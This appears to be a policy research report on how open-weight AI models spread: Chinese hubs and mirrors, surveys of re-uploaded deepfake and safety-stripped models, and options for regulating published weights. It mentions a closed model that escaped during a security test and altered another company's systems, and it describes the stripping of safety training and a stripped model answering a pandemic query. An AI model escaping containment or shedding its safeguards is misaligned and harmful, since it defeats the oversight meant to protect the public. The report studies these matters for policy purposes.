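At the end of July 2023, the hub had just over 1,000 models and 2 million developers, according to L-Squared. Two years later, it had more than 70,000 models and 16 million developers, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025). The figures for early 2026 come from *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice*, an article on a Hangzhou city website, and those for April come from the Chinese edition of ModelScope's report, by 戴, 周 and colleagues (2026). The latest user count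 comes from Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, quoted in People's Daily Online's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026).

| Date | Models on ModelScope | Developers or users |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Over 1,000 | 2 million |
| July 2025 | Over 70,000 | Over 16 million |
| Early 2026 | Over 140,000 | Over 20 million |
| April 2026 | Over 170,000 | Over 25 million |
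| November 2026 | No reliable newer count | Over 33 million |

In November 2026, *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation* (廖, 2026) still put the number of models at 120,000, probably from an older count.

ModelScope hosts far fewer models than Hugging Face, which had about 2.56 million model repositories in 2026 according to *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026), about 15 times ModelScope's April total. ModelScope's user count is higher, at 33 million, compared with the more than 13 million developers that 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* reports for Hugging Face. The two companies may count users differently, and neither figure shows how many people download models in a given month.

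ModelScope often has the models that people in China want, including foreign ones. A July 2025 ModelScope update lists 2,662 new models, among them Google's Gemma 3n and the German image model FLUX.1 Kontext. Its coverage of Chinese models has improved too. In 2023, L-Squared found companies reluctant to contribute to hubs that their competitors ran. By April 2026, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were publishing on ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, according to 戴 and colleagues. ModelScope also attracts users with free computing time.

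China also has several smaller hubs. In 2023, Baidu's AI Studio required contributors to use Baidu's own machine-learning software, which meant extra work for anyone who used the more common PyTorch. Gitee had few models then, and a search for "Llama" returned about 200 results, compared with more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. Gitee's owner, OSChina, has since opened a separate model hub. MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, a guide to a language-processing library, lists five sources users can choose from, including HF-Mirror, ModelScope and Gitee AI, and warns that none of them has every model.

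### Who bore the cost

L-Squared expected the block to affect hobbyists and beginners much more than researchers at companies and universities, who could often keep using Hugging Face through legal VPNs. Hobbyists and beginners were less likely to have a stable VPN. Some who had one were afraid to use it after the authorities confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who had worked through one.

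Companies that wanted to offer chatbots to the Chinese public could get files from Hugging Face through a VPN, but draft security requirements would have barred them from using almost any of those files in a product. The draft prohibited training on information that China blocks, which by then included the datasets on Hugging Face. It also prohibited building on models that had not been registered with the regulator, and almost no model on the site had been.

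On September 30, Johnson7788 wrote to China's cybersecurity response centre that training models had become almost impossible. For people who only wanted public files, the worst period may have lasted a few weeks, until they learned about HF-Mirror. Even with the mirror, users without a VPN still could not log in, request gated models or take part in discussions on the original site. Beginners might miss the discussions more than the files, since the discussions often explain why a model won't run.

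### The forecast that China would fall behind

China moved ahead in open-weight models, although one Zhihu user had predicted that, in AI at least, it would "inevitably be behind" if it shut itself off like this. By Raschka's comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in the world in December 2026. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. A Hugging Face report, summarised in *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026), counted about 2.05 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's. These figures exclude ModelScope.

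Even if automated systems made many of these downloads, the gap is large, and the forecast was clearly wrong about the industry as a whole.

The block may still have done harm. Chinese AI might have grown even faster without it, and some students may have given up after repeated failed downloads. The success of the companies behind Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi is little evidence about those students, because such companies could keep using Hugging Face legally and published their models there. To measure the loss, researchers could compare how many beginners published their first model in mainland cities and in Hong Kong, which is outside the national filter, before and after September 2023.

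There is also no good evidence that the block caused the growth by protecting domestic hubs. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) instead connects the growth to American limits on exports of advanced chips. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of Chinese language-model repositories on GitHub rose by 0.143 per repository, compared with 0.012 for American ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that open models became more attractive in China as access to chips and foreign services became less certain. They also describe long-standing government support for open source.

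Jin and colleagues' results are correlations, and the causes are hard to separate because the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, about five weeks after Hugging Face became unreachable. They also found that Chinese developers adopted American open models extensively, which suggests that the block did not cut those developers off from foreign work. But they measured adoption partly through GitHub activity, so they would have missed people who had trouble reaching foreign sites in general.

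### A failed block or a change of gatekeeper

If the purpose was to keep foreign weights out of China, the block failed. People can get most public models through HF-Mirror, many through ModelScope, and the rest with a VPN. A user needs only one of these routes to work, as in the earlier calculation.

The block may also have given Chinese authorities more control over which models people download. When people in China downloaded from Hugging Face directly, the authorities could not see which model they chose and had no power over the company. The operators of HF-Mirror and ModelScope can see the full address of every file users request. An official could tell either operator to refuse a particular model and leave the rest available, which a network filter could not do. Alibaba, which runs ModelScope, has a large business in China to protect. HF-Mirror's maintainer should not be hard to find,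 since he accepts payments and publishes a link to his GitHub account.

It is unknown whether the authorities have used this power. There seems to be no public record of an order to ModelScope to remove a model. Gitee, a code-hosting platform, set a precedent in May 2022 when it hid many public repositories and announced that its staff would review projects before publishing them. A model hub could do the same without announcing it, and users might assume that nobody had uploaded the missing model.

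Researchers could look for such filtering by checking whether Hugging Face, HF-Mirror and ModelScope each carry models that Chinese censors would probably dislike, such as Perplexity's R1 1776. They would need to check equally popular models on harmless subjects too, because most of Hugging Face's models are missing from ModelScope. If HF-Mirror refused a file that Hugging Face still offered, that would be stronger evidence, since a relay should normally return whatever the original site has. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

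There is better evidence that the authorities tolerate HF-Mirror. MindNLP uses it by default and a guide on Tencent Cloud's developer site recommends it, so it is no secret. ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* (2026) found it online in April 2026, about two and a half years after it started, although an automated scan cannot show whether people in China could reach it. Officials may value the mirror because it supplies Chinese developers with useful models, or they may not have decided to act, and they could still close it at any time.

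The government also seems content to let Chinese companies use Hugging Face to reach foreigners. In November 2026, the state-run China Economic Net cited the hub's 41% figure as a sign of Chinese success, without mentioning that most of its readers in China would need a VPN to open Hugging Face.

This arrangement depends on an American company. Nvidia signed an agreement on September 2, 2026, to buy Hugging Face for more than $12.9 billion, and expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (赖, 2026, *英伟达抛千亿收购，中国会出手吗？*). The US Justice Department is reviewing how the purchase would affect competition (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). Chinese commentators worry that Nvidia might treat Chinese models unfairly. OSChina told 钛媒体 that China needs its own independent hubs, but it has an interest in saying so because it runs one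 and is preparing to go public. If Hugging Face refused requests from HF-Mirror, the mirror would stop working even if Beijing wanted to keep it, but models already stored on ModelScope would remain available.

A Chinese removal order would have limits as well, because people also copy files from ModelScope to Hugging Face. *RapidOCR model mirror*, by DjB314, offers exact copies of 302 files from a text-recognition project on ModelScope so that other programs can download them from Hugging Face instead. If ModelScope deleted the originals, people abroad could still download these copies, and so could people in China as long as HF-Mirror relayed them.

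## Surveys of model hubs: how many removed models remain available

People copy models between hubs for many reasons, including to save models that a hub has deleted or may soon delete. In 2026, three research teams published counts of copied models. They studied image generators made for purposes that hubs forbid or restrict, and language models whose safety training someone had removed. Hubs have more reason to remove these models than most other models, so the counts give some idea of what removal achieves.

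### How hubs decide what to remove

Gorwa and Veale write that a hub can judge a model by what its maker intended, how people have used it, or what it could do. Intent is the easiest to check because a moderator can read the model's name and description, while the other two take investigation. A maker can avoid the easiest check by giving the file a bland name and no description.

Hugging Face wrote its rules for models gradually. In August 2022, soon after the GPT-4chan dispute, it published a policy in which it asked users for feedback on models but set no standards for judging them. A new version in June 2023 listed forbidden content, including sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows.

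Hubs often make a model harder to use instead of deleting it. They can switch off the online demo, require an account or leave the model out of search results. Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face's staff considered restricting GPT-4chan to researchers, but could not find a licence or access check that would ensure it was used only for research.

Deletion can be incomplete even on a single site. In 2019, the maker of a program that produced fake nude pictures of women withdrew it after an outcry, and other people posted versions on GitHub. GitHub quickly disabled versions that users reported, but Gorwa and Veale still found several copycats there in autumn 2023. In April 2024, Civitai, a popular hub for image models, advertised private storage that would let users keep access to a model after the site removed it.

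Gorwa and Veale expected governments and campaigners to pressure unwilling hubs through choke points such as payment companies. Payment companies did help change Civitai's rules a year later.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making pictures of particular people, the great majority of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 models they examined closely, 96% depicted women. Most were adapters, small files that work only with an existing image model and change what it produces. Civitai already prohibited sexual pictures of real people but hosted the models that could make them.

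In May 2025 Civitai banned the models too, citing new rules in the United States and Europe and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the makers of nonconsensual pornography at least temporarily. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed their models. Volunteers who had started an archiving effort earlier that month hurried to copy the models to Hugging Face, and some used a program that uploaded them in batches.

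That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported how many of the banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face. The reporter began with a list from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinić of the University of Zurich that gave each deleted model's name, former address and file hash. Their own study, *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026), covers more than 230,000 models on Civitai. The copies on Hugging Face had names such as "Test model" that hid their purpose, but the volunteers had built a separate index matching them to the originals.

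Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, or about a tenth. This is the closest figure to a survival rate in these sources, but it is rough because both numbers are minimums and the reporter could find only copies that the index listed. Others may have been on different sites or private disks, so the true share was probably higher. Still, someone looking for a particular deleted model in July 2025 may well have failed to find it.

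Hugging Face could have found many of the copies itself by comparing its files' hashes with Civitai's, since renaming a file does not change its hash. It did not respond to 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still online more than a week later and that just a few accounts had uploaded much of the material. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed. By July 24 the company had removed some of them, but it had not banned the accounts, which still offered many similar models.

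Nobody appears to have published a later check of the 5,000 models, but there is some evidence about Hugging Face's moderation in general. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a nonprofit's June 2026 test in which seven of nine top image-editing models on the hub undressed a woman in a picture on request. A ban on models of particular people would not cover general-purpose models like these.

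### Copies on eight image-model hubs

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured copying across eight sites that list image models. They searched the sites for 99 keywords based on the hubs' own rules, then had GPT-5 read each model's description and decide whether its maker advertised a harmful use. By the end of May 2026, they had found 23,947 such models. They checked a sample of 500 by hand and found that about 88% of GPT-5's positive labels were correct.

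"Harmful" here means any use that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. About 76% of the models were for sexual content, much of which is legal in many countries, and 38% were for characters or other material that might infringe copyright. Only 935 were for the likeness of a real person.

Wang and colleagues counted each version of a model and each copy on a different hub separately. Their total of 23,947 is therefore the number of listings, and there are fewer distinct models. This affects how to interpret the study's two most striking percentages.

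The study reports that 40.76% of the models were "mirrored across hubs". This counts 9,760 listings that hubs had marked as copied from another site. Of these, 8,318 were on one archive site, which collects models from elsewhere, so every listing there counts as a copy. Without the archive, the share falls to 1,442 of 15,629 listings, or about 9%. Neither percentage measures how many original models have a copy elsewhere, because one popular model can account for several copies.

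The other figure, 11.99%, is the share of the archive's listings that were for models still accessible after Civitai had removed them. There were 997 such listings out of 8,318, and they make up about 4% of all the listings in the study. Calculating a survival rate for removed models would also require knowing how many never reached the archive.

The archive also depends heavily on other companies' storage. About 69% of its listings had at least one direct download link, while the rest only linked to model pages on other sites. Most of the direct links led to Civitai and should stop working once Civitai deletes the file. Hugging Face held files for 2,099 of the listings, and these copies were more useful for banned models.

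These files were in 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. If Hugging Face closed those accounts, many of the archive's links would break at once, much as links on other sites broke when Megaupload was closed. But the hub relies heavily on user reports to find forbidden models, and about 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files, of which Wang and colleagues had identified 365 as harmful. Some of the others may also break the rules, but deleting both repositories could deprive other users of thousands of files that nobody had complained about.

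Most of the archive's listings from April 2025 appeared on April 24, the day after Civitai tightened its safety rules. This looks more like a backup than the mass migration Wang and colleagues describe, since new uploads of such models to Civitai hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

Four developers of these models put long strings of politically sensitive Chinese phrases in the descriptions of 12 models. They hoped to trace unauthorised copies by searching for the phrases, which could also cause strictly moderated platforms to delete the copies automatically.

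### Links shared on 4chan

A hub's listings do not show whether anyone wants the removed models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined what people shared with one another, using 80,366 posts from a 4chan board where users request fake sexual pictures of real people. The posts covered 41 days between January and March 2026 and contained working links to 4,216 models. The models' publishers described 1,451 of them as sexually explicit.

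People had shared 98.7% of the explicit models through one archive, which the researchers leave unnamed to avoid publicising it. Of the models shared this way, 63.0% (about 900) had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available to the board's users through another link.

The figure still doesn't measure how often deletion fails, because the researchers counted only links that worked. The 900 surviving models would be 90% of the total if the original sites had deleted 1,000 comparable models, but only 9% if they had deleted 10,000. People are also more likely to link to an archive when the original page has gone, which raises the share of deleted models among the links.

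Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should concentrate on preventing harmful uploads, since files are hard to erase after release. That advice is reasonable, but deletion may still have reduced how many people found these models. The study did not compare the deleted models with similar ones that stayed on their original sites.

Deleting every model of a celebrity would do little for most of the victims. Almost all the explicit models of particular people depicted female celebrities, but about 56% of the fake pictures and videos on the board showed people who were not celebrities.

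### Language models without safety training

The third study, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), examined language model repositories published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, which gave them 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 rejected about 30% of these as irrelevant. It classed 3,471 of the rest as original models whose makers had removed the safety training, and 8,164 as compressed copies, mostly quantized. Nobody checked these classifications against human judgement, so the size of the error is unknown.

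The study's average of 2.4 copies per original comes from 8,164 copies of 3,471 originals. The copies are unevenly spread. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged about two, and some may have had none. The average counts repositories, so two formats of the same model from one account count as two copies. The second format gives users more choice but does not add a second independent host.

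Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. One of them made 36% and took requests from users, and the owner of another says he is part of the same team. By contrast, 61% of the producers had published only one model. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* cites earlier work by Sokhansanj that found a similar pattern, with the top 5% of producers accounting for 60% of 8,608 models.

Users may rely more on copies of a model than on the original. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) mapped how models on Hugging Face descend from one another. For most models with descendants, the descendants' combined downloads exceeded the model's own, partly because quantized (compressed) versions are popular. If Hugging Face deleted an original but left its quantized versions, many users might not notice.

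### What the percentages measure

| Figure | What the researchers counted | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| 40.76% (Wang and colleagues) | Listings marked as copies from another site | 23,947 listings on eight sites |
| 11.99% (Wang and colleagues) | Listings whose original Civitai had removed | 8,318 listings on one archive |
| 63.0% (Cui and colleagues) | Models deleted at least once from their original site | About 1,430 explicit models with working links to one archive |
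| 52% (10a Labs) | Copies made by three accounts | 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face |
| About 10% (404 Media) | Deleted models found on Hugging Face | At least 50,000 models deleted from Civitai |

Only the last row gives the share of removed models that were still available. The figures of 11.99% and 63.0% are shares of available models that had been removed. Both can be high even if most removed models disappear, because models that disappeared aren't counted. Famous failed takedowns are a poor guide to how often takedowns fail for the same reason, since they leave out the takedowns that worked.

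### Whether copying makes removal futile

10a Labs concludes that removing a model from its original producer's page does not meaningfully reduce its availability. This is probably right for a model with many copies, if the hub leaves the copies up. But Hugging Face could decide to remove originals and copies together, because all 8,164 copies in the count were in its own repositories. The copy-survival formula gives very different results when the files depend on one decision instead of thousands.

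Hugging Face would still have to find the files, and it does not control every source. 10a Labs names Ollama, a popular program for running models with its own online library, as the other main registry, but did not count the copies there. It found that 43% of 1,643 applications using these models mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models, which Ollama offered by default, powered 30% of the applications. If both companies removed the same models, new users would lose the most convenient sources, though other hubs might still have copies.

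The companies may have good reasons not to do this. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The ambiguous group could include security research and adult fiction as well as harmful uses. A policy broad enough to remove most of the copies would affect all of these uses.

After 10a Labs had collected its data, the profile and models of the second-largest copier disappeared from Hugging Face. The account had made 936 copies, about 11% of the total. 10a Labs writes that these "continue to persist as downstream copies", which could be true if other people had saved the files first, but it doesn't report how many remain. Searching for those 936 files would have been a small test of its main claim.

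Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about removal. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, they argue that a few developers and distribution sites are bottlenecks for models that make sexual deepfake videos, and that obstacles can reduce harm even if some people get past them. 10a Labs' data offer some support for this. The number of new applications rose when models became easier to install, several months before the number of new models surged. This is only a correlation, though, and more people may have been building applications of every kind at the time.

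Even if every copy of a model is deleted, people can make a replacement as long as the ordinary model it came from is still available. In late 2025, a new program automated much of the work of removing safety training, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. On image hubs, users can ask others to do the work. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reports a study by Stanford and Indiana University researchers, who found that most paid requests on Civitai were for adapters, not finished pictures. Users could therefore order a new adapter to replace a deleted one.

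Wang and colleagues found that 3,930 of the listed image models were also available through two companies that run models for customers. More than a third of these came from the archive. Withdrawing the hosted versions would cut off users who had never saved a copy, even if the files stayed online.

### The closure of a deepfake site

None of the three surveys included a removal experiment. The closest real-world example involves pictures and videos. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Within a week, a well-known deepfake site closed. Its operators said that an essential service provider had stopped serving it.

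Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They used synthetic control, combining the trends in each site's other categories of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the law and the closure. Posts and requests rose above the estimates on all three sites and stayed there for a prolonged period.

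This resembles the closure of kino.to, whose users also had other sites to turn to. Two of the three sites already had more than five times as many contributors as the one that closed. But the study did not measure total activity across all sites, so activity on these three could have grown by less than the closed site lost. On one of the three, the increase began before either event, and the two events came too close together for the researchers to separate their effects.

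The result may also apply poorly to model files, because users of a deepfake site, like film pirates, keep returning for new material.

A hub with 1,000 forbidden models to remove could run a better test with little extra work. It could record the models' hashes, remove a random half immediately, and remove the rest a month later. Researchers could then search other sites for both groups and compare how many people had obtained them. The delay would be hard to justify for models that depict real people or children, but it might be acceptable for models removed mainly for copyright infringement.

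### Small files

Nearly all the models in these surveys are small. About 95% of the image models that Wang and colleagues found are adapters, which are usually tens or hundreds of megabytes. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes and downloads in about five minutes at 100 megabits per second.

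A volunteer could store about 390 models of that size in the space Kimi K3 needs, so it is cheap to save thousands of small models in case a hub deletes them, including many that hardly anyone will download. The surveys therefore probably overstate how many independent copies of the largest models would remain after a removal.

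## Legal and policy analysis: where published weights might still be controlled

A government that cannot recall a model's published weights can still give orders to the companies and people who publish, store, run or use them. Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can work, but only if applied at the right choke points. In 2026, American officials considered several ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and China drafted rules on exporting its own.

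### The 2025 rule and its exemption

In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export control category for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger rule on advanced chips. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the category covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Published weights were exempt.

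The exemption also affected weights that nobody had published. According to National Law Review, the rule did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If C is the number of operations used to train a closed model, and C_open the number used for the most advanced published model, the rule covered the closed model only if

C ≥ max(10²⁶, C_open)

A model derived from published weights was exempt unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of C_open. Suppose a Chinese company had published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. American companies could then have exported closed weights trained with fewer operations, and anyone could have added up to 10²⁶ operations of training to a published model without losing the exemption. The limits would have loosened as open models improved, presumably because restricting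 closed weights achieves little when similar ones are public.

The rule therefore restricted weights that their owners could already protect but exempted published weights, which nobody could recall. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that publication could become an "escape hatch" for countries that wanted to avoid American controls. Nobody could test this prediction because the government never enforced the rule. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but formally did so only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

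### The dispute over Kimi K3

Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, suggested in August 2025 that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models. Its headline summarized his position as wanting to export them. A year later, the debate was about Chinese models entering the United States. Export law is poorly suited to controlling these models because it mainly regulates what leaves the country.

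One option was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to get chips, but would not by itself prohibit Americans from downloading its models.

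The pressure grew after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that Chinese companies that copied American models through distillation could face sanctions and addition to the Entity List. The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, possibly for training. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

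Moonshot published the weights on July 27 as planned. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described the argument in Silicon Valley the next day. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. The three named companies had commercial reasons to object, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft hosts them and Meta has published its own.

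Part of the dispute was about trade. Some critics feared that free Chinese models would prevent American companies from recovering the cost of developing better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for the best models, and that if customers switch, they have decided the extra quality is not worth the price. This argument addresses the economic complaint but has no bearing on whether a particular model is dangerous.

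The campaign against restrictions seems to have had some success. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the apparent exclusion of open-weight models from the administration's new voluntary safety reviews partly to the campaign (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). But as of mid-October the government had still not published the framework for the reviews, and it remained unclear which models the framework covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

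By late August, Moonshot was in early talks to sell K3 through Microsoft, Amazon and Google's cloud services, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. In November it published the weights of K3.1 Pro. As of early December, the US government does not appear to have banned downloading or hosting either model. Sharma wrote in September that every restriction Congress had enacted worked through the government's own purchasing. For example, a December 2025 defence law gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

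### Six places to apply a rule

A stricter law could apply to any of six groups. The last column gives the best evidence so far that such a law would work.

| Whom the rule binds | What it could require | Who escapes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Tests or a licence before release | Developers abroad | Strong: unreleased weights stay private unless they leak |
| Model hubs | Removal of listed models, or identity checks | Users of foreign hubs, torrents and saved copies | Mixed: removal makes some files harder to find |
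| Cloud hosts | No access to listed models | Foreign hosts and people with their own machines | Little for open weights |
| Businesses | No listed models in their products | Firms abroad, and firms that hide a model's origin | Some: companies avoid models with legal problems |
| Individuals | No download or possession | Anyone the authorities do not find | None for weights |
| Chip sellers | A licence for some customers | Existing models, and developers with other chips | Mostly prediction |

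**Developers.** A government has the most power over model weights before the developer publishes them, when one decision determines whether any copies will circulate. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. In a later article, he cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should excuse the company from testing it.

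Critics usually object that testing the official version of an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered, although this doesn't show that its instructions would have worked. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning and distillation can strip the safeguards from closed models too. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that offers fine-tuning through an API can monitor it and withdraw the resulting model. A better answer is to test altered versions before release, as Tse and colleagues recommend, and to withhold the weights if those versions are too dangerous.

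Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel are hopeful in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards and new standards could make open models safer, but for the most capable models this is still a prediction. American law also cannot make Moonshot submit to tests in China. It could make testing a condition of selling to Americans, as MacCarthy suggests, but a developer that gives its weights away may not care enough about those sales to comply.

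**Model hubs.** Hugging Face is an American company, so a federal order could bind it directly. The order would also have to cover derivatives and quantized copies, which someone would have to find. Americans could then try Alibaba's ModelScope, which the order would not bind. If the government blocked ModelScope too, Americans would be in a similar position to Chinese developers in 2023, who had a working mirror within about seven weeks.

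A hub could instead keep a model online but check who downloads it. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require such checks. It argues that this would destroy the open access that makes the models useful and do little about misuse inside the United States. The second point is hard to dispute, since export rules are not meant to prevent domestic misuse. Checks would also have no effect on anyone who got the file from someone who had already downloaded it.

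**Cloud hosts.** Companies that run models for others matter most for the largest models, which few customers can run themselves. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, as Sharma notes, and this gives governments another way to restrict them. If the Treasury forbade Americans to deal with Moonshot, Amazon could not lawfully sign that agreement. Sanctions on DeepSeek would have had less effect on Microsoft's use of R1, because R1's MIT licence requires no such agreement.

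An order making hosts liable could have a wider effect, depending on how it defined hosting. A cloud company knows which models it sells in its catalogue, but it usually doesn't know what customers have loaded onto rented servers. If the order covered both, it would encourage the company to inspect customers' files, including private ones unrelated to AI. If it covered only the catalogue, people could get around it by renting servers, though this would be expensive for a model as large as K3.

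A ban on commercial use is much easier to enforce than a ban on downloading. Most large companies have lawyers, auditors and customers who would object to an illegal product, so the government would not need to find every copy. Stanford's caution over Alpaca after the LLaMA leak is some evidence of this.

Such a ban would probably remove K3 from well-known American products and have almost no effect on criminals. It would also be expensive for the many American start-ups that MacCarthy says use Chinese open models. Some companies would break the rule without knowing it, a problem federal agencies already have with products built on DeepSeek's models.

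**Individuals.** A law could forbid people to download or possess a model, but enforcing it would mean finding files on private machines. Investigators could trace some people who share a torrent and prosecute them to deter others. Someone who copied the file from a friend's disk would be almost impossible to detect. Even Senator Hawley's 2025 bill did not ban possession. No country seems to have banned possession of a general-purpose language model, so estimates of how well a ban would work are guesses.

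**Chip sellers.** The rule that Commerce adopted on November 19, 2026, restricts the export of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. It is meant to stop Chinese developers from training models on chips they rent abroad. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer belongs to an American company (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Kratsios said Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand.

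This approach seems to avoid the legal argument over whether remote access counts as an export, because Commerce is regulating the shipment of a physical chip and attaching conditions to how the data centre uses it. The rule does nothing about weights that are already public and can only delay the next model.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) predicts that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may slip to 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. The six-month figure must exclude smaller updates, since Moonshot published K3 and K3.1 Pro 100 days apart.

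If the rule delayed Moonshot by six months and nobody else published a good model in the meantime, the best open-weight model would be about nine months behind the best closed one instead of three, based on Raschka's figures. But Amazon's Ergo was only 177 days behind, so if Amazon kept up that pace, the gap would be closer to six months. The delay could also shrink if Chinese developers switched to Chinese chips. Sharma writes that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it came out. But running a model is easier than training one, so this is weak evidence that Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's for training.

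### Would a ban bind only people who obey the law?

MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a group, but he wants the government to ban any that fail a safety assessment. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes. He argues that an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

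MacCarthy compares this to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, even though some people break those laws. He also doubts that criminals could get a banned model easily. They would need a site like Hugging Face or a cloud company like Amazon, and American law can reach both. A ban would therefore make dangerous models as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as stolen credit cards.

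The evidence partly supports each of them. Peng exaggerates how quickly people can copy the largest models, since K3 can take more than a day to download. But people saved WizardLM-2 in the few hours before Microsoft deleted it, and a government that first had to assess a model would take much longer to act. MacCarthy is wrong that people always need a large American platform, because they can get weights from torrents, ModelScope or a friend's disk and run a small model at home. His argument is much stronger for a model as large as K3.

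MacCarthy's comparisons also show only that governments find imperfect bans worthwhile, not how well this one would work. Someone has to make and transport each gun, while one downloaded file can supply any number of people. Child pornography is closer because it consists of files, but nearly every government opposes it, whereas China promotes open-weight models. Copyright is probably the best comparison, and there the larger British blocks led to a modest rise in paid viewing.

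Whether Peng's objection matters depends on whom the ban is meant to stop. If the government wants to stop American companies from depending on Chinese models, it only needs to reach people who obey the law. A ban on commercial use could achieve this even if millions of hobbyists kept their copies. MacCarthy's proposal is aimed at dangerous models, so it has to keep them from a few people planning a biological attack, which is much harder.

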